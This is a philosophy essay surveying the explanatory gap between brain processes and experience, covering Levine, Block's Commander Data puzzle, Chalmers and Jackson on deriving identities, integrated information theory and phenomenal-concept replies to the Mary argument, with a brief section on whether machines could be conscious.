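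This research explains some things about how pain feels, such as why a stubbed toe hurts twice, but each explanation assumes a link between a nerve process and a feeling. For example, the speed of A-delta fibres explains why the sharp pain comes first only if we assume that activity in those fibres leads to a sharp pain. It doesn't explain why that pain is sharp, or why there is any feeling at all. The comparison with uranium is also too favourable, because chemists could already explain the properties of other elements by their atomic structure. Neuroscientists have no comparable explanation of why any experience feels as it does.

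Polger and Sufka reply that identity is already a necessary connection, so nothing more is needed to tie the feeling to the brain process. They mention but set aside a stronger demand from Chalmers and Frank Jackson, that the connection should also be necessary from the point of view of someone who knows the physical facts. Levine's test has much the same requirement, and evidence that the identity is true does not meet it.

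### Does the feeling suit the role?

Farkas, in *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap*, takes Levine to be asking why C-fibre firing goes with pain and not with, say, pleasure or the smell of petrol. Farkas answers that C-fibre firing plays a role that the feeling of pain suits. Pain is unpleasant, so it makes people avoid harm. It has a felt location, which directs them to the injury, and worse injuries generally hurt more. Smells would suit this role badly. Someone who had hurt a knee and a hand might have to pick out onion and burnt toast in a single odour to learn where the injuries were.

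On this view, a scientist who had ordinary experiences, but had never learned which nerve process went with which experience, could eventually match them up. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that any feeling could have accompanied any role. But the scientist can do this only because they already know what pain is like. It is no surprise that people avoid pain, given that it is unpleasant, but Levine wanted to know why a process in the nerves should be unpleasant. Farkas grants that the answer doesn't explain why some bodily processes feel like anything at all.

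Red and green are harder to match with roles, because neither is obviously better suited to apples. Farkas cites work suggesting that a perfect swap is impossible because of how colours resemble one another. But Block, speaking on the physicist Sean Carroll's *Mindscape* podcast in January 2026, described people who may come close. Two kinds of cone in the eye are most responsible for red and green vision, and each normally contains a different pigment. One genetic variant puts the first pigment in both kinds of cone, and another puts the second pigment in both. Anyone with both variants would have the pigments swapped. If certain untested assumptions about how the cones connect to later stages of colour vision are right, that person would see red things as others see green ones, and would behave almost normally.

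If so, people can use the word "red" in the same way while still having different experiences. But this would not show that the experience can vary independently of the brain, because the prediction assumes that the experience depends on those later stages.

### C-fibres or D-valves?

Levine's other conclusion was that we could not tell which identity is true. He imagined aliens who behave just as we do when in pain but have hydraulic nervous systems, an example he took from David Lewis. Their "D-valves" open in situations where our C-fibres would fire. If pain is C-fibre firing, these aliens feel no pain, but they do feel it if pain is the wider state of having either C-fibres firing or D-valves open. Studying humans cannot settle the question, since humans have no D-valves and are in the wider state exactly when their C-fibres fire. Asking the aliens would not help either, since they would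 complain of pain in both cases.

Levine thought that explaining why C-fibre firing hurts would solve the problem of deciding whether aliens feel pain, because we would know which features of the firing mattered and could look for them in the aliens. Functionalists face the same problem, since they have to say how closely a creature's organisation must resemble ours for it to feel pain.

Sydney Shoemaker proposed a rule that excludes the wider state if C-fibre firing alone explains what pain does in humans. Levine objected that this rule selects a state by its effects. The rule would identify the state that feels like pain only if pain's role explained how pain feels, which is the point in dispute.

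Balog's *Hard, Harder, Hardest* gives a version that does not need an odd either-or state. Suppose that whenever humans have a certain experience, they are in three states at once: a neural state found only in humans, a functional state that fish can share, and a more general functional state that robots can share too. Brain research might rule out many other candidates for what the experience is and still leave these three. Whether fish or robots have the experience depends on which of the three states it is.

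### Block's harder problem

Block (2002) develops the difficulty in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* by asking whether Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*, is conscious. He supposes that Data's inner states interact in all the ways common sense says ours do, but that Data's brain shares no mechanism with ours that could account for experience.

Data's behaviour is a reason to think he is conscious. Learning how he is built weakens that reason but gives us no good grounds for thinking he isn't. Block adds that we can't say what evidence would settle the matter. Block takes it for granted that other people are conscious and rocks are not, so this is not general scepticism about other minds.

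A physicalist could hold that Data is conscious even though he shares no relevant mechanism with us. Consciousness could be the state of having either our kind of brain process or Data's, or it could be the organisation described by common sense, which Data shares. Block thinks that either view might be true but that we could have no good reason to believe it.

He argues that scientists accept identities because of what they explain. If freezing is the formation of a lattice of H2O molecules, we can explain why ice floats, because the lattice is less dense than the liquid. Molten glass hardens without forming a lattice. One could define freezing as either process, but this would explain nothing extra, so scientists treat them as two different processes. An either-or account of consciousness would also explain nothing extra.

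Identifying pain with its commonsense role leaves something different unexplained. The identity might help to explain why people in pain cry out, but if psychologists discovered that pain makes sounds seem higher, it would not explain that effect in the same way.

This is uncomfortable for anyone who believes, as Block does, that experience is real and probably physical. The only kind of physicalism they could have reason to accept implies that Data feels nothing, which they have no good reason to believe.

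Brian McLaughlin replied that behaviour is evidence of consciousness only because it is evidence of a physical make-up similar to ours. People think that babies are conscious, but they would not think so of a robot that merely behaved like one. McLaughlin concluded that once we know how Data is built, we should deny that he is conscious. That goes too far, since losing evidence that Data is conscious does not give us evidence that he isn't. Block also points out that consciousness itself could cause similar behaviour in beings made of different materials.

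Hartry Field and David Papineau suggested that there may be no fact about Data to discover. If explorers found an alien plant with tissue somewhat like wood, they could simply decide whether to call it "wood". Block answers that such a decision would not settle the question about Data, because even if we reserved the word "conscious" for creatures built like us, we could still ask whether Data's states feel like ours. Block's answer is convincing if one already accepts that there is always a fact about whether one state feels like another, but Field and Papineau's suggestion gives physicalists a reason to doubt that.

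Another proposal is to look for laws of human experience and test whether Data obeys them. One such law is that the felt strength of a stimulus grows as a power of its physical strength. But Data would obey some human laws and not others. To tell which ones mattered, we would have to separate the laws of consciousness from those that apply only to human brains, and we could not do that without already knowing whether Data was conscious.

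Levine regards the puzzle of whether other creatures are conscious as a direct result of the explanatory gap. Block thinks the puzzle is at least partly separate, since the gap could trouble someone who had never thought about other minds. Closing the gap for humans also might not solve the puzzle. If scientists showed that a certain oscillation explains our experiences, they could look for it in silicon brains, but a creature without it might be conscious for some other reason.

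### Machines

Block told Carroll that machines may have "access consciousness" without having any experience. Access consciousness means that information is available for reasoning, decisions and reports. In his recent article "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", as Carroll describes it, Block suggests that experience may depend on how a system carries out its computations as well as what it computes. A system made of different chemicals might still be conscious if it had the same sort of physiology. *AI and Consciousness*, a book-length survey of the debate, lists Block among those who think conscious AI is a distant prospect, if it is possible at all.

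*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) argues that evidence could support the claim that biology makes special kinds of information processing possible, but not the claim that biology is special in itself. Experiments could show that brains process information in ways that computer chips do not. Showing that experience depends on those differences would be harder, for the reason Levine gave about C-fibres and D-valves.

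Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish five levels for describing a system, including its behaviour, its computations and its physical causal structure. They combine evidence about each level with a judgement of how likely it is to be the one that matters for consciousness. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models have the capacity for consciousness run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, a range they warn is not empirically established. The result depends as much on which level one thinks matters as on how one interprets the evidence about the models.

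## Do identities need to be explained?

Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens might ask why he used two names, but it would make no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens, as if he could have been somebody else. Many physicalists answer Levine in the same way. If pain is C-fibre firing, they say, there is only one thing, and nobody has to explain why a thing is itself.

Levine came to accept that identities have no explanation in this sense. But people who have studied chemistry don't keep wondering why H2O should be water, whereas people who know a great deal about nerves do wonder why C-fibre firing should hurt. A common explanation is that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that water is H2O, but not that C-fibre firing is pain. In the physical description, that person would find a liquid that behaves as water does, but no mention of how pain feels.

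Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, rejects this account. He asks what we could explain with an identity derived from the physical facts that we could not explain with one accepted on ordinary evidence.

### What a derivation might explain

The case of Twain and Clemens rules out the identity itself as the thing that needs explaining, so Papineau then considers our belief in the identity. Frank Jackson has argued that materialists would have no basis for identifying everyday things with physical ones if they could not derive the identities. Papineau replies that there is other evidence for identities, such as two things always occurring together or behaving alike. For example, water and H2O both expand on freezing, which is good evidence that they are the same, even though people learned this about water by watching it freeze rather than by reflecting on the meaning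 of "water".

The next candidate arises if pain is a functional state of the kind Putnam had in mind, which humans and octopuses could share. One could then ask why C-fibre firing amounts to pain in humans, and answer that it has the right causes and effects. Papineau points out that this answer works equally well whether people learned what pain is by analysing the concept or by research.

Behaviour remains to be explained. If pain is C-fibre firing, and C-fibre firing makes people pull their hands away, then we know why pain makes them do so. Again, it makes no difference how we came to accept the identity.

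Papineau concludes that an identity that cannot be derived leaves no fact unexplained, and that the gap must come from people's reluctance to believe the identity. He is right about the facts of belief and behaviour, as Levine had conceded, but those facts do not include how pain feels. Papineau would reply that the fact that C-fibre firing feels like this is simply the fact that C-fibre firing is pain, which he has already dealt with.

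The trouble with this answer is that people can understand a fact when they think of it in one way but not in another. Seeger gives an example in *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*. Since water is H2O, "water boils at 100°C" and "H2O boils at 100°C" report the same fact. But someone who knew the chemistry of H2O, but not that water is H2O, could explain only the second. So an explanation may be missing even if there is no further fact to explain.

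Polcyn (2005), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Explanatory Gap*, distinguishes three meanings of "Why does C-fibre firing feel like this?" The first is why a thing is itself, which makes no sense as a question. The second is a request for evidence that the two concepts pick out one thing, which physiologists may be able to supply. The third is why a state of the nerves should fit the description "feels like this" at all. The corresponding question about water has an answer, because the chemistry of H2O explains why it is clear, liquid and drinkable. Polcyn thinks the question about pain has no answer, so the identity could be well supported and still not be intelligible.

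Polcyn adds that it seems incoherent for a physical state to have a non-physical description. This goes too far, since "that very wet thing" can describe a dog without using the vocabulary of physics. His main point still holds if chemistry settles the facts about water in a way that neuroscience does not settle the facts about pain.

### Deriving the facts about water

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, defend that contrast. They hold that something is fully explained in more basic terms only if it can in principle be derived a priori from the basic facts. Scientists need not carry out the derivation, which would be far too long for any human being.

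Nor do Chalmers and Jackson claim that physics is enough by itself. They allow the reasoner four kinds of information, which they abbreviate as PQTI:

- P, all the truths of microphysics, including its laws
- Q, all the truths about what experiences anyone has
- T, a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what P and Q require
- I, a "you are here" marker that tells the reasoner who and when they are

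For water, the derivation runs roughly as follows:

1. From the positions, masses and motions of particles, the reasoner works out where the large bodies of matter are, how they behave and what they consist of. Some are liquid, fill lakes and consist of H2O.
2. The truths about experience tell the reasoner how this liquid looks and tastes to people.
3. The marker shows that the liquid is in the reasoner's own surroundings. Without it, the reasoner might be on a planet where XYZ fills the lakes.
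4. The statement that there is nothing else rules out some further, non-physical stuff that does the same things.
5. Anyone who has the concept of water can now tell that this liquid is water.
6. So water is H2O.

The starting material contains all the empirical information. Step 5 uses only the concept of water, and Chalmers and Jackson deny that the step requires a definition. They compare it with a well-known kind of example about knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most people judge straight away that the inferred belief is true and justified but is not knowledge. They need neither further evidence nor a definition of knowledge, which philosophers have spent decades failing to find.

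### Block and Stalnaker's objections

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker had argued in "Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap" (1999) that such derivations are impossible even for water. In one passage that Chalmers and Jackson quote, a woman who may never have heard of molecules receives a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of water boiling. She cannot deduce that the description is of boiling, because for all she knows her surroundings are like those on Twin Earth. This shows that she needs the marker in step 3, which Chalmers and Jackson already include.

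Block and Stalnaker also imagine "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that does everything the motion of molecules does. If it existed, there would be two kinds of heat, so heat would not simply be molecular motion, although the physics would be the same. Block and Stalnaker say that people dismiss ghost heat because they prefer simple theories, not because of what "heat" means. Chalmers and Jackson agree that scientists rely on simplicity to find out what the world contains. The reasoner in their derivation doesn't have to find out what the world contains, because step 4 supplies that information.

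Block and Stalnaker's more serious objection is to step 5. People may be able to decide from an armchair what to call "water", but that does not make the decision a priori, because they draw on theories and habits of reasoning absorbed from science. Chalmers and Jackson reply that people can also apply their concepts to an imagined world in which those background beliefs are false. For instance, someone can judge what would count as water in a disorderly world, so the justification for that judgement can't depend on the belief that the world is orderly. Experience may have shaped the concept without serving as evidence for what people infer with it.

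The reply is persuasive for general beliefs of this sort, but less so for words whose use people had to settle as they learned more. When people discovered that "jade" covered two different substances, they said that there were two sorts of jade. Chalmers and Jackson suggest that such decisions either followed from the concept people already had or made a vague concept more precise. It is hard to see how anyone could tell which had happened in a given case, so the claim that concepts settle such matters in advance is hard to test.

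### Where the empirical premise goes

Seeger sets out two ways of explaining why water boils at 100°C. The first fits Chalmers and Jackson's view, and the second fits Block and Stalnaker's. The two explanations differ in which steps rest on evidence.

| Step | If the identity is derived | If the identity is a premise |
|---|---|---|
| H2O molecules with a certain average energy behave in a certain way | Chemists discovered it | Chemists discovered it |
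| Having that energy is being at 100°C, and behaving in that way is boiling | It follows from the concepts | Scientists accept it because of what it explains |
| Whatever plays the role of water around here is water | It follows from the concept of water | The explanation does not need it |
| Water is H2O | It follows from the steps above | Scientists accept it because of what it explains |
| Water boils at 100°C | It follows from the steps above | It follows from the steps above |

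The second explanation looks circular. Scientists use the identity to explain why water boils when it does, and they accept the identity because it explains such things. Seeger thinks the circularity is harmless, because scientists judge a theory as a whole, by how well it accounts for the evidence.

The first explanation depends on whether people can derive facts about boiling from facts about molecules by concepts alone. Seeger discusses some examples from the philosopher Ansgar Beckermann. It does seem a priori that a disc rotates around a point if all its parts revolve around that point. Beckermann also thought it a priori that an object is transparent if light rays pass through it. But "transparent" means that one can see through the object, and people had to discover that seeing depends on light. Chalmers and Jackson can accept this, because they include the connection between light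 and visual experience in the information they give the reasoner. But the more such facts they include, the less the derivation resembles an explanation of water by physics alone.

Papineau doubts that anyone could derive "water is H2O", and he thinks identities involving names or words like "today" are clearer exceptions. Nobody could deduce from physics that today is Tuesday, but that fact puzzles no one. Chalmers and Jackson would again point to the marker. They also argue that a person with all the relevant information could deduce that Twain was Clemens. Suppose someone accepts that a man whose parents called him Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* under the name "Mark Twain", and that our use of the name goes back to him, but insists that Twain never existed. They disagree with us only about how to use a name.

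The same test shows how pain is unusual. A dualist can accept that C-fibres fire exactly when people are in pain, and still deny that the firing is the pain. This does not look like a disagreement about words. Chemists who know how H2O behaves and where it is need no further experiment to discover whether it is water, even if Block and Stalnaker are right that the derivation of the water facts is not strictly a priori. Chalmers notes in *Joe Levine's Purple Haze*, a set of slides about Levine's book, that Levine grants this difference between pain and water, although he sides with Block and Stalnaker about a priori entailment.

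### Gappy identities

Levine had not always agreed with them. In 1993 he thought that explaining water began with a more or less a priori analysis of the concept. By the end of the decade, as Seeger shows, he had dropped this view and held that people accept "water is H2O" because of its explanatory power. He then needed another way to distinguish that identity from "pain is C-fibre firing", since a physicalist could say that people should accept the pain identity for the same reason.

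Levine's answer was that some identities are "gappy", meaning that someone can intelligibly ask for an explanation of them. On his view, "pain is C-fibre firing" is gappy and "water is H2O" is not. In *Transparency and the Explanatory Gap*, Trogdon (2021) draws a similar contrast between transparent explanations and those that leave a "residual open question".

This describes the difference accurately but does not explain its source. Chalmers raises a related worry about Levine's use of the idea. Levine wanted to say that zombies are conceivable in a way that a world physically like ours but without water is not. He therefore called a situation "thickly" conceivable if adding all the non-gappy identities to it produces no contradiction. Adding "water is H2O" rules out the world without water. Only a gappy identity would rule out zombies, so they stay conceivable. But if the gap defines the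 sense in which zombies are conceivable, the fact that they are conceivable cannot also explain the gap.

Seeger offers two explanations of why the identity of pain is gappy. One is that the concept of water specifies a causal role and the concept of pain does not. This brings back the conceptual analysis that Levine had tried to do without. The other, which comes from Beckermann, is that "water" works like a name, whereas "pain" works more like "soluble in water". Once scientists tell us what water is, no further explanation is needed, but when they tell us that salt is soluble, we can still ask why, and they answer by describing how salt and water molecules interact. The comparison shows how a further question can make sense. But solubility can be explained because "soluble" means that something dissolves in water, and scientists can show that molecules do that. If "pain" has no such definition,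 the comparison doesn't show what an answer would look like.

*The Explanatory Gap Account and Intelligibility of Explanation* (Kostić, 2011) describes Levine's own suggestion, which distinguishes thin concepts from thick ones. A thin concept presents very little to the person who uses it. The concept of a cat is thin because it is a mental symbol with the right connection to cats and needs no particular image or feeling. The concept of pain is thick because the experience itself presents pain to the thinker, with a definite quality. On Levine's suggestion, an identity seems to leave an explanatory gap when one side of it is a thick concept.

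This is at least a start on an explanation. When people think of pain, its quality is vividly present to them, and nothing in the description of C-fibres matches it. But a physicalist then has to explain how a single property can be so fully present through one concept and not at all through another. Levine thought nobody had explained this.

Kostić objects that Levine has shown only that the two concepts differ. To conclude that no intelligible explanation is possible, Levine would also have to show that such explanations come only from analysing concepts, which Kostić denies. The objection is fair, since people may understand things in other ways. But Kostić would still need an example of people coming to understand a feeling in one of those ways.

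Michael Tye argued that something needs explaining only if it could in principle be explained. He also argued that the nature of our concepts guarantees that no physical account could explain how pain feels, and he concluded that how pain feels needs no explanation. Polcyn answers that people might have good reason to expect an explanation even if they can never have one. Tye's principle seems too convenient, because it implies that no permanent mystery would count as a mystery.

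### A law under another name?

If nothing more basic explains the identity, physicalists have to accept it without explanation. Chalmers and Jackson think this makes their position much like property dualism. A property dualist explains experiences by the physical facts together with basic laws that link brain states to experiences. An a posteriori physicalist uses identities in place of those laws. The evidence for either the laws or the identities is that certain brain states and certain experiences go together, and nobody can derive either from anything else. Chalmers and Jackson grant that the two theories disagree about what exists, but they say that the theories' explanations have the same structure, and that the identities connect the physical facts to experiences but leave the explanatory gap open.

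So far this is hard to dispute. But they also argue that the physicalist's identity would really be a law. On their account, a fundamental law of nature just is a basic regularity that would still have held in different circumstances. If the connection between C-fibre firing and pain is basic in this way, it is a law, even if physicalists call it an identity.

Physicalists have no good reason to accept this definition. An identity does not link two things and could not have been otherwise, whereas most philosophers who believe that laws link brain states to experiences think those laws could have been different. Pain might also have no physical effects if a law merely linked it to a brain state, but it would have them if it were that brain state. Calling the identity a law therefore rejects the physicalist's theory rather than redescribing it.

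Physicalists still have a problem with the number of identities they need, because people can feel many kinds of ache and see a great many shades of colour. If each experience had its own identity, unrelated to the rest, physicalists would have to accept a very long list of identities without explanation. In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Block proposes a requirement that would help. Whenever two experiences feel alike, a physicalist should hold that they do so because of a physical similarity between them. Two shades of red, for example, would look alike because the brain states involved were alike in some specific respect.

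Block directs this requirement against philosophers who think it is enough to define a mental state by its role and then find what fills that role. That procedure might identify one state in humans and another in octopuses without explaining what makes both feel like pain. Physicalists who met his requirement would have something to explain even if identities as such need no explanation, and their identities would form a system. They could explain why crimson looks more like scarlet than like green, but that would not explain why any of the brain states involved has a look at all.

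### Integrated information theory

Some scientists hope to do better by starting from experience. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, identifies the quality of each experience with a structure of causes and effects in a physical system. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, including Tononi, define a brute identity in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) as a claim that two things are one, presented as a fundamental fact with no rationale. They think any theory that begins with physics and then tries to reach experience will end in a brute identity.

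Their theory therefore begins with introspection, listing features that every experience is supposed to have, such as existing for itself and being made up of parts. For each feature, it gives a causal property that the physical basis of experience must have. The elements of the resulting causal structure should correspond one to one with those of the experience. When a person sees a page, for example, they experience its regions as extended and related to one another, so the physical basis should contain causal relations with the same arrangement. Hendren and colleagues think that applying the same principles to space, time and objects makes the identity feel explanatory, and even intuitive.

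If the correspondences hold up, they would meet something like Block's requirement, because the structure of an experience would match a structure in the brain. But the theory reaches the causal structure by translating features of experience into causal terms, which already assumes that experience and causal structure belong together. The theory does not leave experience out, because it begins there, but someone who knew only the causal structure still could not infer that it felt like anything.

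The theory is also least developed for the qualities that troubled Levine. Hendren and colleagues say that introspection can break the experience of space into parts to some extent, but not the redness of red. They propose to supplement introspection with studies in which people rate how similar colours look. Such ratings show how experiences relate to one another, but Hendren and colleagues accept that matching ratings are not direct evidence that two experiences are the same. Even if the theory succeeds, it won't help physicalists much, since its authors regard experience as more fundamental than the physical terms in which they describe it.

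## How could concepts of experience produce a gap if there is only one property?

Defenders of the phenomenal concept strategy agree with Levine that identifying an experience with a brain state is unlike identifying water with H2O. According to *Phenomenal concepts* (Sundström 2011), they attribute everything unusual about the case to the concepts people use to think about their experiences, and hold that nothing is wrong with those concepts. Most of them already accept physicalism because of what experiences cause, and want to show that the gap is no reason to give it up. They do not offer the strategy as an argument for physicalism.

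### What Mary learns

The usual test for the strategy is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, the neuroscientist in the black-and-white room. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she first saw red. C. D. Broad had made a similar point in 1925 about an archangel who knew all the chemistry of ammonia but could not predict its smell. Jackson's version became known as the knowledge argument. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, sets it out in a form due to Martine Nida-Rümelin, which runs roughly as follows:

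1. In the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
2. When she leaves, she learns something about human colour vision that she could not have known in the room.
3. So there was a fact about human colour vision that she did not know.
4. So some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

Some philosophers reject step 2. Daniel Dennett thought that people underestimate how much Mary could work out from complete physical information. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that she gains only abilities, such as the ability to imagine red. Jackson later became a physicalist, but his physicalism does not rely on the phenomenal concept strategy. In *Physicalism and the A Priori*, he writes, "A physicalist has to be an a priori physicalist."

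Defenders of the strategy accept step 2 and deny that step 3 follows. Suppose that the experience of red is brain state B. In the room, Mary already knew that people are in B when they look at ripe tomatoes. When she sees a tomato, she can think, "This experience is brain state B." The thought is new to her, but she may already have known the fact that makes it true. Similarly, someone can know that Mark Twain was a writer without knowing that Samuel Clemens was. On this view, Mary has gained the concept she expresses with "this experience".

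Nida-Rümelin uses the story of Marianna to separate getting a concept of an experience from using it. Marianna moves from a colourless room to one with paint splashed at random on the walls. She can attend to her experience of a red splash and ask whether this is what it is like to see red. Mary could not ask that question in her room because she had no such experience to attend to. Ball adds that Marianna could answer the question if she knew which light each splash reflected.

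Sundström compares Mary to someone who knows that there are two things in front of her but not that their number is the square root of four, because she has never heard of square roots. The comparison shows how a person can lack a thought without lacking a fact. But once this person learns what a square root is, she can work out by reasoning that the number is the square root of four. After her release, Mary has both the concept of the experience and the concept of B, but she still does not seem able to work out that the experience is B. A successful account of her new concept therefore has to explain both why she could not have it in the room and why no reasoning connects it with the concept of B once she has it.

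### Recognising an experience

Brian Loar thought the new concept was recognitional. Someone walking in the desert might notice an unfamiliar cactus and soon be able to pick out others as "one of those", without a name or description for the kind. Loar thought people can recognise their experiences in a similar way. After seeing a few red things, Mary can think of the experience, "there it is again".

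The concept consists of this ability and the thoughts it makes possible. It refers to the property that triggers the ability. Balog (2009), in *Phenomenal Concepts*, quotes Michael Tye's more exact version, in which the concept refers to a quality if people who introspect under normal conditions apply the concept when, and because, their experience has that quality. If the quality is B, Mary's concept refers to B, whether or not she realises it.

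Mary could not have the concept in the room because people normally cannot recognise what they have never encountered. Neuroscience does not give her the concept either because, as Macdonald (2004) explains in *Mary Meets Molyneux*, having the concept of B does not enable anyone to recognise their own experience of red directly. When Mary does recognise the experience, she does not rely on a description that she could compare with what she knows about B. Peter Carruthers, in *Phenomenal concepts and higher-order experiences*, calls such concepts "purely recognitional", meaning that they have no conceptual ties to physical concepts or to concepts of causal role.

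But the concept of the cactus is just as isolated. Suppose a botanist tells the walker that the plants belong to a species with a certain genetic make-up. The walker could not have worked this out by reflecting on "one of those", and the botanist could not have reached the walker's concept from the genes alone. Yet once people have the evidence, nobody wonders how that species could be one of *those*. So the isolation of a concept does not by itself produce an explanatory gap. Sundström notes that Loar, Levine and Papineau all think something further is necessary, whereas Tye appears to think isolation is enough.

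The cactus leaves no gap because the walker recognises it by its ribs and spines, and a botanist can explain why plants with those genes grow them. Mary does not recognise her experience by some further feature that neuroscientists could explain in this way. Loar similarly suggested that the experience itself is involved in how the concept presents it. I think this is the right answer to the question about the cactus, but it means that recognition does not explain the gap. The explanation depends on how the experience enters into the concept, which an ability to recognise things does not settle. Balog points out that a person could be wired up to recognise states of someone else's brain, which would not give them a concept of how those states feel.

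Papineau's *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* raises another objection to the idea that recognition fixes what a concept refers to. If a concept refers to whatever its owner recognises as falling under it, the owner can never recognise anything wrongly. Tye mentions normal conditions to leave room for mistakes, but he then has to say which conditions are normal.

Macdonald makes a different objection, to philosophers such as Tye who count the concept of red as a phenomenal concept. A person can learn to recognise squares by touch or by sight, and young infants match shapes they have felt with shapes they see, apparently without having learned to connect the two senses. Macdonald takes this to suggest that there is a single concept of a square rather than one for each sense. If so, needing a certain kind of experience to acquire a concept does not show that the concept is distinct. This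 is a good point about concepts of the things people perceive, but it does not affect Loar, as Macdonald acknowledges. Loar's concepts are of experiences, and seeing a square is a different experience from feeling one even if a single concept of a square covers both.

### Learning what time it is

"I", "now" and "this" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them and when. John Perry, Jenann Ismael and John O'Dea have each compared concepts of experience to indexicals. On this account, Mary's concept is a kind of mental pointing that refers to whichever experience she is attending to when she uses it.

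The account gives an ordinary reason why learning physics does not give someone the concept. A prisoner in a windowless cell might have a complete history of the world, with a date and time for every event, and still not know what time it is now. Nobody concludes from this that there are non-physical facts about the time. If Mary's ignorance were like the prisoner's, it would not show that there are non-physical facts about experience either.

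When a guard tells the prisoner that it is three o'clock, the prisoner learns which moment in the history is the present one. Mary seems to learn more. Suppose that she has a clock in her room and knows that at noon her colleagues will put her into state B for the first time. She can prepare the thought "I am now in state B" and think it when the clock strikes. She then knows who is in the state and when, but she could not have worked out from this thought beforehand what B would be like. Adding a "you are here" marker to her physical information, like the one Chalmers and Jackson gave their reasoner, would not have helped her either. Once the prisoner knows the time, nothing about its being three o'clock still needs explaining, whereas Mary can know that she is in B and still wonder why B is like this.

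Mary also had indexical concepts before she left. As Ball points out, she could already think of whatever experience she was attending to as "that". She lacked an experience of red to point at, and giving her one adds more than a new use of an old word. Balog mentions a related objection from Chalmers. I can suppose that the experience I am pointing to has a different character from its actual one, so thinking of it as "this" is not the same as thinking of it by its character.

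Papineau once favoured an indexical account but gave it up because indexicals change their reference. Suppose you see a bird at the bottom of the garden and think, "I haven't seen that in here before." The next day you picture the bird and wonder if it was a migrant. You may use the word "that" both times, but your concept refers to the same bird, which is why you can store information about the bird under it. Mary likewise needs a concept that keeps its reference if, the day after seeing the tomato, she is to wonder whether a sunset will give her the same experience.

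Perry can reply that the experience guides the pointing. That would distinguish Mary from the prisoner, but only by what guides her, not by anything indexicals have in common. Janet Levin, according to Balog, takes the opposite view that these concepts point to types of experience without any mode of presentation, and that physicalists should reject the demand for an experience to be "present" in the concept. Levin then doesn't have to explain how the experience is present, but it is hard to say what Mary has found out about red, and defenders of the strategy were supposed to agree that she finds out something.

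### Different evidence

Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin appeal to the conditions under which people are justified in using a concept. Mary is justified in thinking "I am having this experience" simply because she has it and attends to it. To be justified in thinking "I am in state B", she needs a brain scan, or a theory and some observations. On Hill and McLaughlin's account, this role in her thinking makes her concept of the experience phenomenal.

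The account also connects the concept to what it refers to. When I judge that there is a tree outside, my evidence is a visual experience, which is distinct from the tree, but when Mary judges that she is having the experience of red, her evidence is that experience itself. Hill and McLaughlin, whom Balog quotes, say of sensory states that "we experience them, but we do not have sensory experiences of them".

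People use different faculties to apply the two concepts, so evidence for applying one does not by itself justify applying the other. Mary can therefore suppose that the experience is present without B, or B without the experience. Hill and McLaughlin argue that the two would seem only contingently connected even if they were necessarily identical. This extends Nagel's point about two kinds of imagination, because someone who reads a description of a brain without picturing anything still uses concepts with different rules of evidence.

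The difficulty is that people often have separate kinds of evidence for one thing without finding this puzzling. With my eyes closed, I can feel that my arm is raised, while someone across the room can see that it is. Nobody is baffled that the arm I feel is the arm they see. Sundström calls this sort of problem "overgeneration", because the account predicts that people will be troubled by identities that do not trouble them.

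Hill and McLaughlin can answer that the feeling in my arm is evidence about the arm but is not the arm, whereas an experience is evidence for itself. That difference is real, but appealing to it replaces the general claim about different evidence with a claim specifically about experiences. They then need to explain how an experience can be both what a thought is about and part of the thinker's evidence.

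### Quoting an experience

A quotation contains what it refers to, so one can mention the word "zymurgy" by putting it in quotation marks, even without knowing what it means. In 2002 Papineau proposed that phenomenal concepts have a similar form, "the experience: —", with an actual or imagined experience filling the blank. Balog defends a version of this idea and compares the experience to the ink in which the thinker writes the concept. Block holds a similar view, that a feeling can be part of the thought about it. Such accounts are called constitutional because they hold that the experience partly constitutes the concept.

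When Mary read about brain state B in her room, she was not in B, so she had no experience to put between the quotation marks. Now that she has seen red, her thought "this experience is brain state B" contains the experience on one side and a description on the other. She cannot infer the description from the experience, because the experience does not describe anything, and no amount of description would give her the experience. The account also explains why she can't be wrong when she thinks "I am having this experience", because she could not form the thought without having it.

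It is less clear why containing an experience should make a concept refer to it. Most concepts do not refer to things by containing them. The concept of an atom consists of atoms, as Balog remarks, but that is not why it refers to them. Balog answers that reference also depends on the concept's role in thought, just as quotation marks work only because people use them in a certain way. This is plausible, but the physicalist must then describe that role without mentioning how anything feels. Levine doubts that the physical presence of an experience in a concept could explain acquaintance, the way the experience is present to the mind.

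People also think about pain when they are not in pain. A patient leaving the dentist can correctly think, "I am not having that pain now." If the concept had to contain the pain, this thought would be false whenever anyone had it. The concept could contain an imagined pain instead, but the patient might equally think, "I am neither having that pain nor imagining it."

Balog distinguishes basic uses of a phenomenal concept, which contain the experience, from derivative uses, as when Mary thinks that Sam is tasting a lemon. Balog doubts that a derivative use depends on having had the experience before, because of an example of Dennett's in which an exact duplicate of Mary comes into existence by chance. The duplicate has never tasted anything, but she seems able to think about the taste of lemon just as Mary does. Balog therefore suggests that she has the concept because, if she did taste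 a lemon, she would recognise the taste as the one she had been attributing to other people. Someone who had never tasted a lemon, and was not a duplicate of anyone who had, would not recognise it in this way. The proposal seems right about who has the concept, though it brings recognition back into an account that was meant to improve on accounts based on recognition.

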